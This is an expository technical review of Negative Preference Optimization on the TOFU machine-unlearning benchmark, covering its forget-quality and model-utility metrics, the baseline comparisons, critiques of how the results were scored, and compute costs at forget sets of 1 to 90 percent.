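# Negative Preference Optimization on the TOFU unlearning benchmark

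## The TOFU benchmark and how it scores forgetting

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is a training method meant to make a language model forget chosen parts of its training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Negative Preference Optimization* and tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of invented authors and then has to forget them. Their evidence that NPO works on language models comes from two TOFU scores, forget quality and model utility.

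Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. Language models memorise some of what they train on, including personal details and copyrighted text, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted. Deleting a record from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. Training a new model without the record is sure to remove its influence, and Zhang and colleagues call this the best approach in principle but often intractable in practice because of the cost. Unlearning methods aim for the same result by briefly training the existing model further.

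Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this aim. Training involves chance, so retraining on the same data can produce different models. On their definition, a method unlearns exactly if the models it produces have the same distribution as models retrained without the forget set (the data to be forgotten), and approximately if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. A retrained model may still guess a few facts about someone it never read about, so wrong answers are not the goal, and a model that refuses every question about that person does not behave like a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues find TOFU broadly consistent with their definition because it includes a retrained reference model, but they complain that several later papers use TOFU without it.

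### Two hundred invented authors

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. In an earlier trial with a looser prompt, most of the 50 authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles kept reusing the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The final prompt therefore specified each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' professions, and the researchers seeded the book titles with words from real books listed on Goodreads.

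They then finetuned two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. Llama's ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the model's answer, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. Unlearning starts from this finetuned model. The reference for success is the retrained model (Maini and colleagues say "retain model"), which starts from the same pretrained network but trains only on the authors to be kept. Because the invented facts enter during finetuning, building this reference takes one more finetuning run and no new pretraining. However, TOFU therefore does not test the forgetting of anything learned in pretraining, a limitation Maini and colleagues acknowledge.

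The three official tasks ask the model to forget 2 authors (40 questions) in Forget01, 10 authors (200 questions) in Forget05 and 20 authors (400 questions) in Forget10. The remaining question-answer pairs form the retain set. Compute may grow only linearly with the size of the forget set, so a method can make a fixed number of passes over that set and use retained examples in proportion to its size. On the benchmark's website, Maini and colleagues note that this rule excludes retraining from scratch, which would otherwise solve every task perfectly. Their concern is that the owner of a very large model who receives a request to forget one person should not have to pay for a new model. They grant that a linear limit may not be the best way to express this.

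The benchmark questions the model on four sets:

- the forget set;
- the retain set, for which TOFU earmarks 400 pairs that no official task asks a model to forget;
- Real Authors, with questions about actual writers;
- World Facts, with general knowledge.

The retain set, Real Authors and World Facts are progressively less related to the forgotten material, and damage seems to decrease in that order. When Maini and colleagues made Llama forget 5 percent of the authors with a variant of gradient ascent (training that raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set), ROUGE fell sharply on the retain set, fell less on Real Authors, and barely changed on World Facts.

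### The Truth Ratio

A model can stop reciting a memorised sentence and still rate the true fact well above a false one. To catch this, Maini and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to right and wrong answers, whatever it would actually write. For a question *q* the Truth Ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

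Here *ã* is a paraphrase of the right answer, the five *â* are wrong answers built on the same template, and |*a*| is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not penalized for their length.

In the paper's example, the question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The original answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The paraphrase gives historical fiction as her "primary literary genre", and a wrong answer replaces "Historical Fiction" in the paraphrase with "Romance". The formula uses the paraphrase because finetuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on.

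If a model gives the paraphrase a per-token probability of 0.8 and the wrong answers an average of 0.2 (invented numbers), the ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the correct answer. A model not trained on anything about Montenegro should give the genres similar probabilities, so its ratio should be near 1. The ratio may still be well above or below 1 on any single question, because some wrong answers sound more likely than others. Forgetting is therefore judged against the retrained model's ratios rather than a fixed value.

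### Model utility

Model utility measures what the model can still do. It combines three metrics (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L recall and the Truth Ratio) on three datasets (the retain set, Real Authors and World Facts), for nine numbers in total. For this score, Maini and colleagues rescale the Truth Ratio to max(0, 1 − *R*), so that higher is better for all nine numbers, and take their harmonic mean, which is nine divided by the sum of the reciprocals.

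TOFU uses the harmonic mean to calculate model utility so that one very low score pulls the result down sharply, even if the others are high. For eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80, while the harmonic mean is 0.08. Model utility does not include performance on the forget set.

### Forget quality

Testing the definition of unlearning directly would mean training many models with and without the forget set and comparing the two populations. Guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies, which is out of reach for large language models. Maini and colleagues make do with one unlearned model and one retrained model, and compare them across questions:

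1. Compute the Truth Ratio of every forget-set question under the unlearned model, and again under the retrained model.
2. For each of the two lists, plot the cumulative distribution: for every value *x*, the share of questions whose ratio is *x* or less.
3. Find the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This is *D*.
4. Convert *D* and the number of questions into a p-value with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This p-value is the forget quality.

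The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap of at least *D* if both lists were random draws from the same distribution. A tiny value means the two models visibly differ on the forget set. Maini and colleagues preferred this test to a t-test because two distributions can have similar means and medians but different shapes. Zhang and colleagues treat a forget quality above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, the same threshold Maini and colleagues use. Some later papers, including *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value as forget quality, which puts the threshold at about −1.3.

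A high p-value means that the test detected no difference between the two distributions, but the sample may be too small to reveal a real one. The appendix to the TOFU paper describes forget quality as "a measure of the confidence" that the distributions are the same. A p-value cannot measure this, because its calculation assumes that they are the same. The test also ignores which question each ratio came from, so two models could pass as identical even if their ratios differed on questions about Carmen Montenegro and every other author, as long as the overall distribution of ratios matched.

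A low forget quality does not always mean that a model retains the forgotten knowledge. Maini and colleagues ran the test on the original pretrained Llama, which had not been trained on any of the 200 authors. It scored 0.165 on Forget01, 0.030 on Forget05 and 0.003 on Forget10, falling below the threshold on two of the three tasks. This is probably because the retrained model had learned the style of TOFU answers from the authors kept in its training data, while the pretrained model had not. Forget quality is therefore sensitive to any difference from the retrained model that shows in the Truth Ratios, whether or not it relates to the forgotten facts.

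### Why scores from different tasks do not compare

The number of questions has a large effect on the score. According to the TOFU appendix, with *n* questions in one list and *m* in the other, the test declares a difference at significance level α when

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

and the p-value is the smallest α for which this holds. Setting *m* equal to *n* and solving for α gives

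$$p \approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}$$

which is also the approximation in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026). Since *n* sits in the exponent, the same gap produces wildly different scores on the three tasks. The figures in the table are a worked example, computed from this formula and not taken from any paper. Forget10 appears with 300 questions instead of 400 because Zhang and colleagues, following the TOFU setup, score a random sample of at most 300.

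| Task | Questions scored | Forget quality when *D* = 0.2 | Largest *D* that still reaches 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget01 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Forget05 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| Forget10 | 300 | 0.00001 | 0.11 |

A model with a gap of 0.2 from the retrained model easily passes Forget01, the smallest task, but clearly fails Forget05 and Forget10. The largest gap that passes Forget10 is just over a third of the largest that passes Forget01.

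The TOFU paper's own measurements show the effect. Before any unlearning, Maini and colleagues scored the Llama model finetuned on all 200 authors and got 5 × 10⁻⁴ on Forget01, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on Forget05 and 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ on Forget10. Inverting the formula gives gaps of roughly 0.45, 0.41 and 0.38 (again assuming 300 questions for Forget10). The gap narrowed a little from task to task while the score dropped by more than fifteen orders of magnitude. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* that the fivefold larger sample in Forget05 gives the test more power, so all their p-values decrease. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moves forget quality to an appendix because the values are so often tiny.

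Forget quality can still rank methods within one task. But a method that scores 0.4 on Forget01 and 0.00001 on Forget10 has not necessarily done a worse job on Forget10, because the test becomes more sensitive as the number of authors to forget grows. This explains part of the apparent difficulty of forgetting more authors.

### Gibberish can score well

Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish can get a high forget quality even though its weights are far from those of the retrained model. Such a model may assign similar, very low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its Truth Ratios can resemble the retrained model's. Maini and colleagues therefore say that forget quality should not be read without model utility, which is very low for a model that outputs gibberish.

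It is less clear than the warning suggests how easily gibberish passes. According to the appendix, the metric should give a model with random weights a high p-value on the forget set. But in the results just below, the random model scores 5 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the three tasks, about as badly as the finetuned model, which has unlearned nothing. Maini and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch. Perhaps the random model's truth ratios all fall near 1, while a retrained model's are more spread out. If so, a broken model passes only if its ratios happen to have a similar spread.

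Such cases do occur, and model utility does not always reveal them. Turani and colleagues tested GRUN, which trains a gate to select which questions trigger an edit to the model's internal activations. On Forget01, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of GRUN reached a forget quality of 0.58 and kept model utility at 0.67, the same as before unlearning. Yet when a gibberish classifier scored its answers about the forgotten authors, the average probability of clean text was only 0.07. Model utility leaves out the forget set, so it does not measure gibberish that appears only there. The reply from Maini and colleagues holds for a model that has broken down everywhere, which is how their own baselines tended to fail.

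### The first results

Maini and colleagues tested four baselines: gradient ascent, two variants that add a term to protect the retain set, and training the model to answer "I don't know". On Forget01, model utility held up fairly well, but no baseline raised forget quality above 0.01 for Llama or 0.001 for Phi. Training Phi for ten epochs instead of five did not raise any of them above 0.05. (Zhang and colleagues later measured some baselines above 0.05 on Forget01.) On the larger tasks, a few models reached a high forget quality but became unusable. Some produced gibberish on all four question sets after only two epochs. When asked what came next in the career of the invented author Raven Marais, one unlearned Llama model began a sentence about a successful series, then repeated "running running running". Maini and colleagues concluded that none of the four baselines unlearned effectively.

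## NPO against the baselines at 1, 5 and 10 percent

Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the probability of the forget-set answers to try to undo what the finetuned model learned. Zhang and colleagues attribute GA's failures to the fact that it keeps pushing just as hard after the model has forgotten an answer, so they designed NPO to push less as the model forgets.

### The loss functions

Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* after question *x*, and let π_ref(*y*|*x*) be the same probability under the finetuned model, which stays fixed as a reference. E_F is an average over the forget set and E_R an average over the retain set. The baselines combine four terms, and training minimises their sum:

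| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GA | $E_F[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$ | makes forget-set answers less likely |
| RT | $-E_R[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$ | keeps retain-set answers likely |
| KL | $E_R[D(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x))]$ | keeps predictions on the retain set close to the finetuned model's |
| IDK | $-E_F[\log \pi(\tilde{y} \mid x)]$ | makes a refusal *ỹ*, such as "I don't know", more likely on the forget set |

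*D* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. GA+RT, GA+KL and IDK+RT each add two of these terms with equal weight. Maini and colleagues call them "gradient difference", "KL minimization" and "preference optimization". IDK+RT is ordinary training on new targets drawn from a list of 100 refusals, and it never compares two answers, despite the name "preference optimization".

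Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which was built for training on human judgements, raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For unlearning, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is the true answer from the forget set. Maini and colleagues also tried DPO but found it unstable. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need paired answers. The version Zhang and colleagues tested uses the NPO loss with an added offset that depends on how far the model has drifted from the reference model.

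NPO is what remains of DPO after deleting the preferred answer:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,E_F\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The positive number β controls how soon the push to lower a forget-set answer's probability fades. As that probability approaches zero, the NPO loss approaches its lower bound of zero. The GA loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of the probability goes to minus infinity. NPO+RT and NPO+KL add the same retain terms as their GA counterparts.

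### How the push fades

Both methods move the model's weights in the direction that lowers log π(*y*|*x*). NPO multiplies each example's contribution by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

whereas GA in effect uses *W* = 1 throughout. At the start of unlearning the two models are identical, so *W* is exactly 1 and the first NPO step is a GA step. Suppose β = 0.1. Once the log-probability of an answer has fallen by 10, the ratio of the two powers is e⁻¹, or 0.37, and *W* is 2 × 0.37 / 1.37, about 0.54. After a fall of 50 it is about 0.013, and that example has almost stopped influencing the training. For an answer of 25 tokens, a fall of 50 means that the typical probability per token has dropped to about a seventh of its old value.

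The same calculation for other values of β shows how much depends on the choice:

| Fall in log-probability | GA | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 | 4 × 10⁻²² |

NPO is nearly the same as GA when β is very small, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the two coincide in the limit as β goes to zero. With β = 1, NPO's gradient weight is almost zero once an answer's log-probability has fallen by 10. The choice of β therefore matters, but their paper gives β = 0.1 for DPO and KTO on TOFU and no value for NPO. A plausible guess is also 0.1, which is the NPO default in OpenUnlearning, a software package for unlearning experiments, according to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025). Even at that setting, the weight has little effect in the first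 steps. In *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), Fan, Liu and colleagues, including Zhang, Lin and Mei, later tried to fix this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof covers logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, not language models.

A test of the idea used a small artificial classification problem with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, where the distance to a retrained model could be measured directly. Every method except IDK+RT came very close to the retrained model on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. But on the retained examples, GA and GA+RT kept drifting away from it, while NPO+RT and DPO+RT drifted slowly and then levelled off.

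### The experiments on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues compared twelve methods on TOFU using Llama-2-7B-chat: GA, DPO and NPO, each alone, with +RT and with +KL, plus IDK+RT, KTO and KTO+RT. Unlearning ran for 10 epochs (passes over the forget set) with a batch size of 32. The learning rate rose to 10⁻⁵ during the first epoch and then declined linearly. All reported scores are averages over five random seeds.

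Ten epochs come to only 12 gradient steps on Forget01, 60 on Forget05 and 120 on Forget10. The larger tasks therefore give GA more steps in which to damage the model, as well as more authors to forget.

The results appear only in plots, so the scores in the next table are rough readings. The last column converts them into the gap *D* between the Truth Ratio curves, using the approximation from the previous section.

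| Task | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 | Highest forget quality (approximate) | Implied gap *D* (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget01 | all three NPO variants and some baselines | 0.75 to 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Forget05 | NPO variants only | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Forget10 | NPO+RT, while keeping most of its utility | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 |

On Forget01, the three NPO variants score near the top of the forget quality scale, with model utility competitive with the baselines. The methods differ little in utility, since even the lowest curve stays at about 0.4, compared with about 0.6 for the finetuned model. The task shows that NPO can work, but it is a weak test of whether NPO is needed because a few baselines also pass the 0.05 threshold for forget quality.

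NPO and the baselines differ clearly on Forget05, where no version of GA, DPO or KTO reaches the forget quality threshold of 0.05, and neither does IDK+RT. Every baseline fails again on Forget10, and Zhang and colleagues report that only NPO+RT combines meaningful forget quality with well-preserved utility. They do not say whether plain NPO or NPO+KL also crossed the threshold but with a greater loss of utility.

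The best score falls steeply from Forget05 to Forget10, but the gap it implies between NPO+RT and the retrained model barely widens, from about 0.08 to about 0.1. Most of the drop in score comes from the larger number of questions in Forget10. The implied gap is wider on Forget01, even though the score is highest there. By this measure, NPO+RT imitates the retrained model about as well with 20 authors to forget as with 10, although the estimates are too rough to rank the tasks.

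### Peaks and plateaus

The course of each run supports the explanation that GA's push away from the forget data does not fade, while NPO's does. On Forget01, where Zhang and colleagues scored the model after every gradient step, GA and GA+RT reached their best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. On Forget05 and Forget10, their forget quality peaked below 0.05 before dropping to extremely small values. Under plain GA, model utility also fell quickly to zero on Forget05. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern catastrophic collapse. To avoid it, someone using GA would have to stop at the right moment, but the researchers found no regularity in when that moment comes.

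The forget quality of the NPO variants rose for several epochs and then levelled off. Their KL divergence from the finetuned model on the forget set followed the same pattern, while under GA and GA+RT it exploded. Some earlier unlearning methods deliberately maximise this divergence. The TOFU runs are evidence against this approach, because a retrained model still writes fluent answers in the TOFU style, so a model that moves too far from the finetuned one also moves away from the retrained one.

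A few sample answers from Zhang and colleagues show the difference. One forget-set question asks what the parents of the invented author Ji-Yeon Park did for a living. The true answer is that her father was an occupational therapist and her mother a meteorologist.

- GA produced only the fragment "narr", over and over. It did the same when asked about a retained author and about the first president of the United States.
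- IDK+RT replied "I have no enlightenment on that subject", one of the 100 refusals in its training data. It answered the other two questions correctly.
- NPO+RT made the father a blacksmith and the mother a midwife, and changed the author's name to Ji-Yeong. It too answered the other two questions correctly.

Whether the invented blacksmith is better than the refusal depends on the aim. The refusal is surely better for a company that only wants to stop the model from revealing a fact, because it misleads nobody. But if the aim is to match the retrained model, the invented answer is closer, because that model would probably make something up too.

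IDK+RT may fail the forget-quality test for a related reason. Its loss makes refusals more likely but does not push the probability of the true answer below that of the false ones. If true and false answers become less likely together, the Truth Ratio still shows that the model was trained on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues add that refusal-based methods tend to refuse common-sense questions too. In the published samples, DPO+RT did this when it claimed not to know the first president, but IDK+RT did not.

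### How much retain loss to add

Adding the retain term protected utility, as expected, but Zhang and colleagues were surprised that it also improved forgetting. On Forget10 they trained NPO+RT with retain-term weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Utility rose with every increase in weight. Forget quality rose up to a weight of 2, where it reached about 0.2, and was lower at 5.

They conjecture that the retain term preserves the templates and sentence structure of TOFU answers while the NPO term removes particular facts. The resulting model would then fill the right template with the wrong names, as the retrained model does. This fits the low forget quality of the original pretrained Llama, which had been trained on neither the TOFU authors nor the style of the answers. The drop at a retain weight of 5 may be due to the optimizer, AdamW, which is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. Raising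 the retain weight therefore shrinks the share of each step that goes to forgetting without making the steps larger.

The test also shows that part of NPO+RT's success on Forget10 comes from the retain data. GA+RT used the same data and still collapsed, so the retain term is not enough by itself. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a similar sweep of weights for GA+RT, and a larger weight on the retain term might have delayed its collapse.

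### Is the comparison fair?

The main plot shows each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. Finding that epoch requires comparison with a retrained model, and a user who had one would not need unlearning. The same rule applies to every method and, if anything, favors GA, whose forget quality is high only briefly. Still, selecting the peak makes the scores higher than a user could count on.

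This objection is partly resolved by the fact that NPO levels off during training. A user who stops at a late epoch chosen in advance should get a score near the plateau, while the same user running GA would get a broken model. However, the user still has to choose β, the retain weight and the number of epochs, and on a real dataset there may be no retrained model to check those choices against.

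Averaging over seeds can also hide failed runs. If four runs score 0.01 and a fifth scores 0.8, the mean is 0.17, which is above the 0.05 threshold even though four of the five runs failed. This matters little for scores near 0.9, which require nearly every run to do well. But the Forget10 result is only 0.1 to 0.2, so some of its runs may have fallen below 0.05.

The shared learning rate may also have put GA at a disadvantage. In the artificial classification problem, Zhang and colleagues noted that GA is sensitive to the learning rate and tuned the rate separately for each method. GA's rate ended up 10 times smaller than NPO's in one version of the problem and 500 times smaller in the other. On TOFU, both methods used 10⁻⁵, the rate Maini and colleagues had settled on for their baselines after finding that 10⁻⁶ barely changed the model. A rate between these two might slow GA's collapse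 enough to affect the comparison, but neither paper reports results for one.

### Two papers, opposite baseline results

The two papers report conflicting baseline results on Forget01 and Forget05, and their set-ups also differ. In Maini and colleagues' paper, the GA checkpoints with high scores on Forget05 had poor utility.

| | TOFU paper | NPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines above 0.05 on Forget01 | none | some |
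| Baselines above 0.05 on Forget05 | some GA checkpoints | none |
| Llama model named | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
| Epochs of unlearning | 5 | 10 |
| Scoring on Forget01 | once per epoch | after every gradient step |

The difference in models may only be a matter of wording. According to the instructions with locuslab's TOFU code on GitHub, the Llama model finetuned for the benchmark was the chat version.

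Training length and scoring frequency could both affect the Forget01 results. Five epochs on 40 questions amount to about six gradient steps, so the runs in the TOFU paper ended near the point where GA peaked in the NPO paper. More frequent scoring also makes it more likely that a brief peak is recorded. The TOFU paper tried ten epochs, which didn't help, but only on the smaller Phi model. On Forget05, averaging could instead lower GA's peak. If GA peaks at a different epoch in each of five runs, the average curve is lower than any single peak.

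Chance may account for some of the disagreement. According to locuslab's notes, Llama 2 results do not reproduce exactly because of randomness in the software that computes attention, and the figures in the TOFU paper may change. For this reason, locuslab advises users to produce their own retrained reference model. Forget01 is especially sensitive to this variation because it has only 40 questions, so moving one can widen the gap between the curves by 0.025. Widening the gap from 0.30 to 0.325 lowers the forget quality from about 0.055 to about 0.03, which changes the result from a pass to a failure.

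## Forgetting 20 to 90 percent of the authors

TOFU's official tasks require forgetting at most 10 percent of the authors, but Zhang and colleagues make their boldest claim about much larger forget sets. According to their abstract, NPO-based methods were the first to get "reasonable unlearning results" when forgetting at least half of the training data, meaning TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs and not the text from Llama's pretraining. In the introduction, they call these methods the only effective ones for forgetting 50 to 90 percent. The claim depends on a tuned version of NPO+RT. With the standard weights, NPO+RT fails on Forget50 by the researchers' own threshold.

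### Building the larger tasks

Zhang and colleagues created larger tasks by moving authors from TOFU's retain set to its forget set. Forget20 covers 40 authors, Forget30 covers 60, Forget50 covers 100 and Forget90 covers 180. The series ends at 90 percent because TOFU reserves 400 pairs, a tenth of the data, for the retain set. Moving those too would leave no retained authors on whom to measure model utility.

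Measuring forget quality on the larger forget sets would have required new paraphrased and wrong answers for the Truth Ratio, and these might have had a different distribution from the ones GPT-4 wrote for TOFU. To avoid that risk, Zhang and colleagues kept using the Forget10 questions to measure forget quality on all the larger tasks. The Forget50 score therefore comes from at most 300 questions about 20 of the 100 forgotten authors, and the Forget90 score comes from questions about the same 20 out of 180.

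Zhang and colleagues call this a reasonable proxy, and it probably is. GPT-4 invented all the authors from the same kind of prompt, and unlearning treats everyone in the forget set alike, so there is no obvious reason why the model would forget these 20 better than the rest. But the substitution also keeps the test from becoming stricter as the forget set grows. By the earlier approximation for the p-value, a model scored on 300 questions passes if its Truth Ratio curve stays within about 0.11 of the retrained model's. On all 2,000 questions of Forget50, the limit would be about 0.04.

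A fixed number of questions makes the scores from Forget10 to Forget90 easier to compare than those from the three official tasks. The scores still aren't fully comparable because each task has its own retrained model, which is trained on 180 authors for Forget10 but only 20 for Forget90.

### Results with standard and tuned weights

Standard NPO+RT weights the NPO and retain terms equally. The tuned version increases the retain term's weight without changing the NPO term's.

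| Task | Authors forgotten / kept | Retain weight | Forget quality of NPO+RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget20 | 40 / 160 | 1 | above 0.05 |
| Forget30 | 60 / 140 | 1 | above 0.05 |
| Forget50 | 100 / 100 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Forget50 | 100 / 100 | 5 | above 0.05 |
| Forget90 | 180 / 20 | 12 | above 0.05 |

No other method passed 0.05 on Forget20 or Forget30. On Forget50, the standard version of NPO+RT still did much better than the rest, but its score was about 0.001, far below the 0.05 needed to count as meaningful forgetting. The shortfall looks smaller when measured as the gap between the curves. With 300 questions, a score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 0.16, and a gap of 0.11 or less would have passed.

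Raising the retain weight closed that distance. Both tuned runs also kept model utility above 0.55, compared with about 0.6 for the finetuned model.

The best weight seems to grow with the forget set. In the earlier test on Forget10, forget quality was highest at a weight of 2 and lower at 5, but a weight of 5 worked on Forget50, and Forget90 needed about 12. One likely reason is that larger forget sets require longer training. Ten epochs take about 120 gradient steps on Forget10, 620 on Forget50 and 1,120 on Forget90, so the NPO term has many more steps in which to damage the model's general style of answering.

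The utility score on Forget90 is harder to interpret because only 400 retained pairs are left. Maini and colleagues draw one retained example for every forget example. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, the model saw each retained pair about 90 times during unlearning, compared with five times during the original finetuning, so high scores on those pairs would not be surprising. But six of the nine numbers in model utility come from Real Authors and World Facts, which are not part of the unlearning data. The harmonic mean of the nine is above 0.55, which would be impossible if any of them were below about 0.12, so the model had not collapsed on either set.

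### The baselines had no tuning

Zhang and colleagues report tuned weights on these tasks only for NPO+RT. Their GA+RT and IDK+RT runs use a weight of 1 for both terms. The successful result on Forget50 therefore compares a tuned method with untuned ones. On Forget90 there is no comparison, because the paper plots only NPO+RT.

This undermines the claim that NPO-based methods are the *only* effective ones at 50 to 90 percent. The weaker claim that they were the *first* is easier to accept. TOFU had appeared only three months before the NPO paper, and its own tasks stopped at 10 percent, so others had had little time to try forgetting more.

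Increasing the retain weight probably would not have made IDK+RT work, because more training on other authors does not stop the model from favouring the true answers about the authors it is meant to forget.

GA+RT is harder to predict. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that GA+RT ended Forget10 with a utility of 0.56 even at equal weights, the same as NPO+RT. Their version of model utility adds three metrics, including one that penalises repetitive text. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, also found moderate utility for GA+RT on Forget10, 0.50 against 0.57 for NPO+RT. But they gave it a forgetting score of almost zero, compared with 0.93 from Yuan and colleagues. This is probably because Zare Zade and colleagues also penalise repetitive answers about the forgotten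 authors.

So a model trained with GA+RT can sometimes keep its knowledge of the retained authors while producing junk about the forgotten ones. A larger retain weight might produce this result more reliably on Forget50 without bringing the model any closer to a retrained one. This is a guess that a few extra runs in the original paper would have settled.

Zhang and colleagues also report only the two weights they chose, not the others they tried or how those scored. A user without a retrained model for comparison therefore has little guidance in choosing a weight.

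### Retraining would have been cheaper

On the largest TOFU tasks, unlearning takes more compute than retraining, although it is meant to take less. The next table, calculated from the published settings and not found in either paper, gives the number of times a model trains on a question-answer pair. Unlearning runs for ten epochs over the forget set, and retraining runs for five epochs over the retain set. The middle column assumes one retained pair for every forget pair.

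| Task | Unlearning, forget pairs only | Unlearning, with retained pairs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget10 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Forget20 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Forget30 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 14,000 |
| Forget50 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Forget90 | 36,000 | 72,000 | 2,000 |

On Forget10, unlearning clearly takes less compute than retraining, and on Forget20 it takes the same amount when retained data is included. It takes at least twice as much as retraining on Forget50 and at least 18 times as much on Forget90. The table slightly understates NPO's compute because it leaves out computing the finetuned model's probability for each forget-set answer. Stopping after five epochs would halve the compute for unlearning, but Forget90 would still take far more than retraining. TOFU's linear-compute rule is meant to exclude retraining, but for a forget set of 3,600 pairs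 it allows more than enough compute to retrain.

Forget90 is a stress test, not a proposed way to save money. It checks whether a method keeps the model stable over a thousand steps of unlearning most of what it learned in finetuning, with very little retain data. NPO+RT passed, at least with a tuned weight. Retraining takes little compute here only because TOFU's facts enter the model during finetuning. For facts learned in pretraining, it would mean training a new model on what Maini and colleagues describe as trillions of tokens of web text.

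That reply is right about cost, but it also makes the percentages less impressive. The 90 percent is 3,600 short answers from a small finetuning set, which would be a tiny share of a training set with trillions of tokens. Forgetting them is not evidence that NPO could remove most of what a language model knows.

The percentage depends on what else is in the training data. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses all 4,000 TOFU pairs as the forget set and 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, as the data to keep. The model has to forget every TOFU author, but the forget set is only about 15 percent of the combined dataset. The experiments use different models and scores from those on Forget50 and Forget90, so they cannot confirm or refute those results.

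### Later tests above 10 percent

Most later work uses the official tasks. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists 1, 5 and 10 percent as the sizes of a TOFU forget set, and the experiments in *LEAF-OPD* (2026) use the same three. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) nonetheless describes NPO as especially effective for unlearning 50 to 90 percent of training data, but does not mention that this required a specially chosen retain weight. No later paper appears to have repeated Forget50 or Forget90 as a single task scored by forget quality.

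Two groups have reached the same totals by removing authors in a sequence of separate requests, which is closer to how a company would receive deletion requests. Yuan and colleagues ran nine rounds of 10 percent each, using the authors not yet forgotten as the retain set. They too stopped at 90 percent because some data had to remain for training and evaluation.

One of their own two methods trains the model to assign equal probability to all possible next tokens on forget-set text, and the model kept its utility throughout. The other trains the model to refuse questions about forgotten authors while protecting its answers about the rest, but utility declined in the last few rounds and was close to zero at 90 percent.

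The refusing model's decline was mostly on Real Authors and World Facts, and it still answered questions about the retained authors. When Yuan and colleagues added Alpaca examples to the shrinking retain set so that it never fell below 2,000 examples, much of the loss went away. At high percentages such as Forget90, then, having too little data to retain can be as much of a problem as having a lot to forget.

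NPO had trouble much earlier when forgetting requests came in sequence. In ten rounds of 1 percent each, its utility fell to zero within a few rounds, although it had survived forgetting 10 percent at once. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the reference model. Each request normally uses the model left by the previous request as its new reference, so the weight *W* in NPO's gradient returns to 1 and unlearning restarts at full strength. Keeping the original finetuned model as the reference stabilised NPO's utility, but this requires storing a model that retains everything people have asked to have deleted.

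Zare Zade and colleagues later ran two sequences, removing 50 percent of the authors in steps of 5 percent and 90 percent in steps of 10 percent. GA collapsed at once, even with ordinary training on the retained authors. NPO started moderately well in both sequences but got significantly worse as the requests accumulated, and so did training the model to say "I don't know". Their own method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is less sharply focused on particular earlier words, was the most stable and averaged close to 75 out of 100 over the steps of 10 percent.

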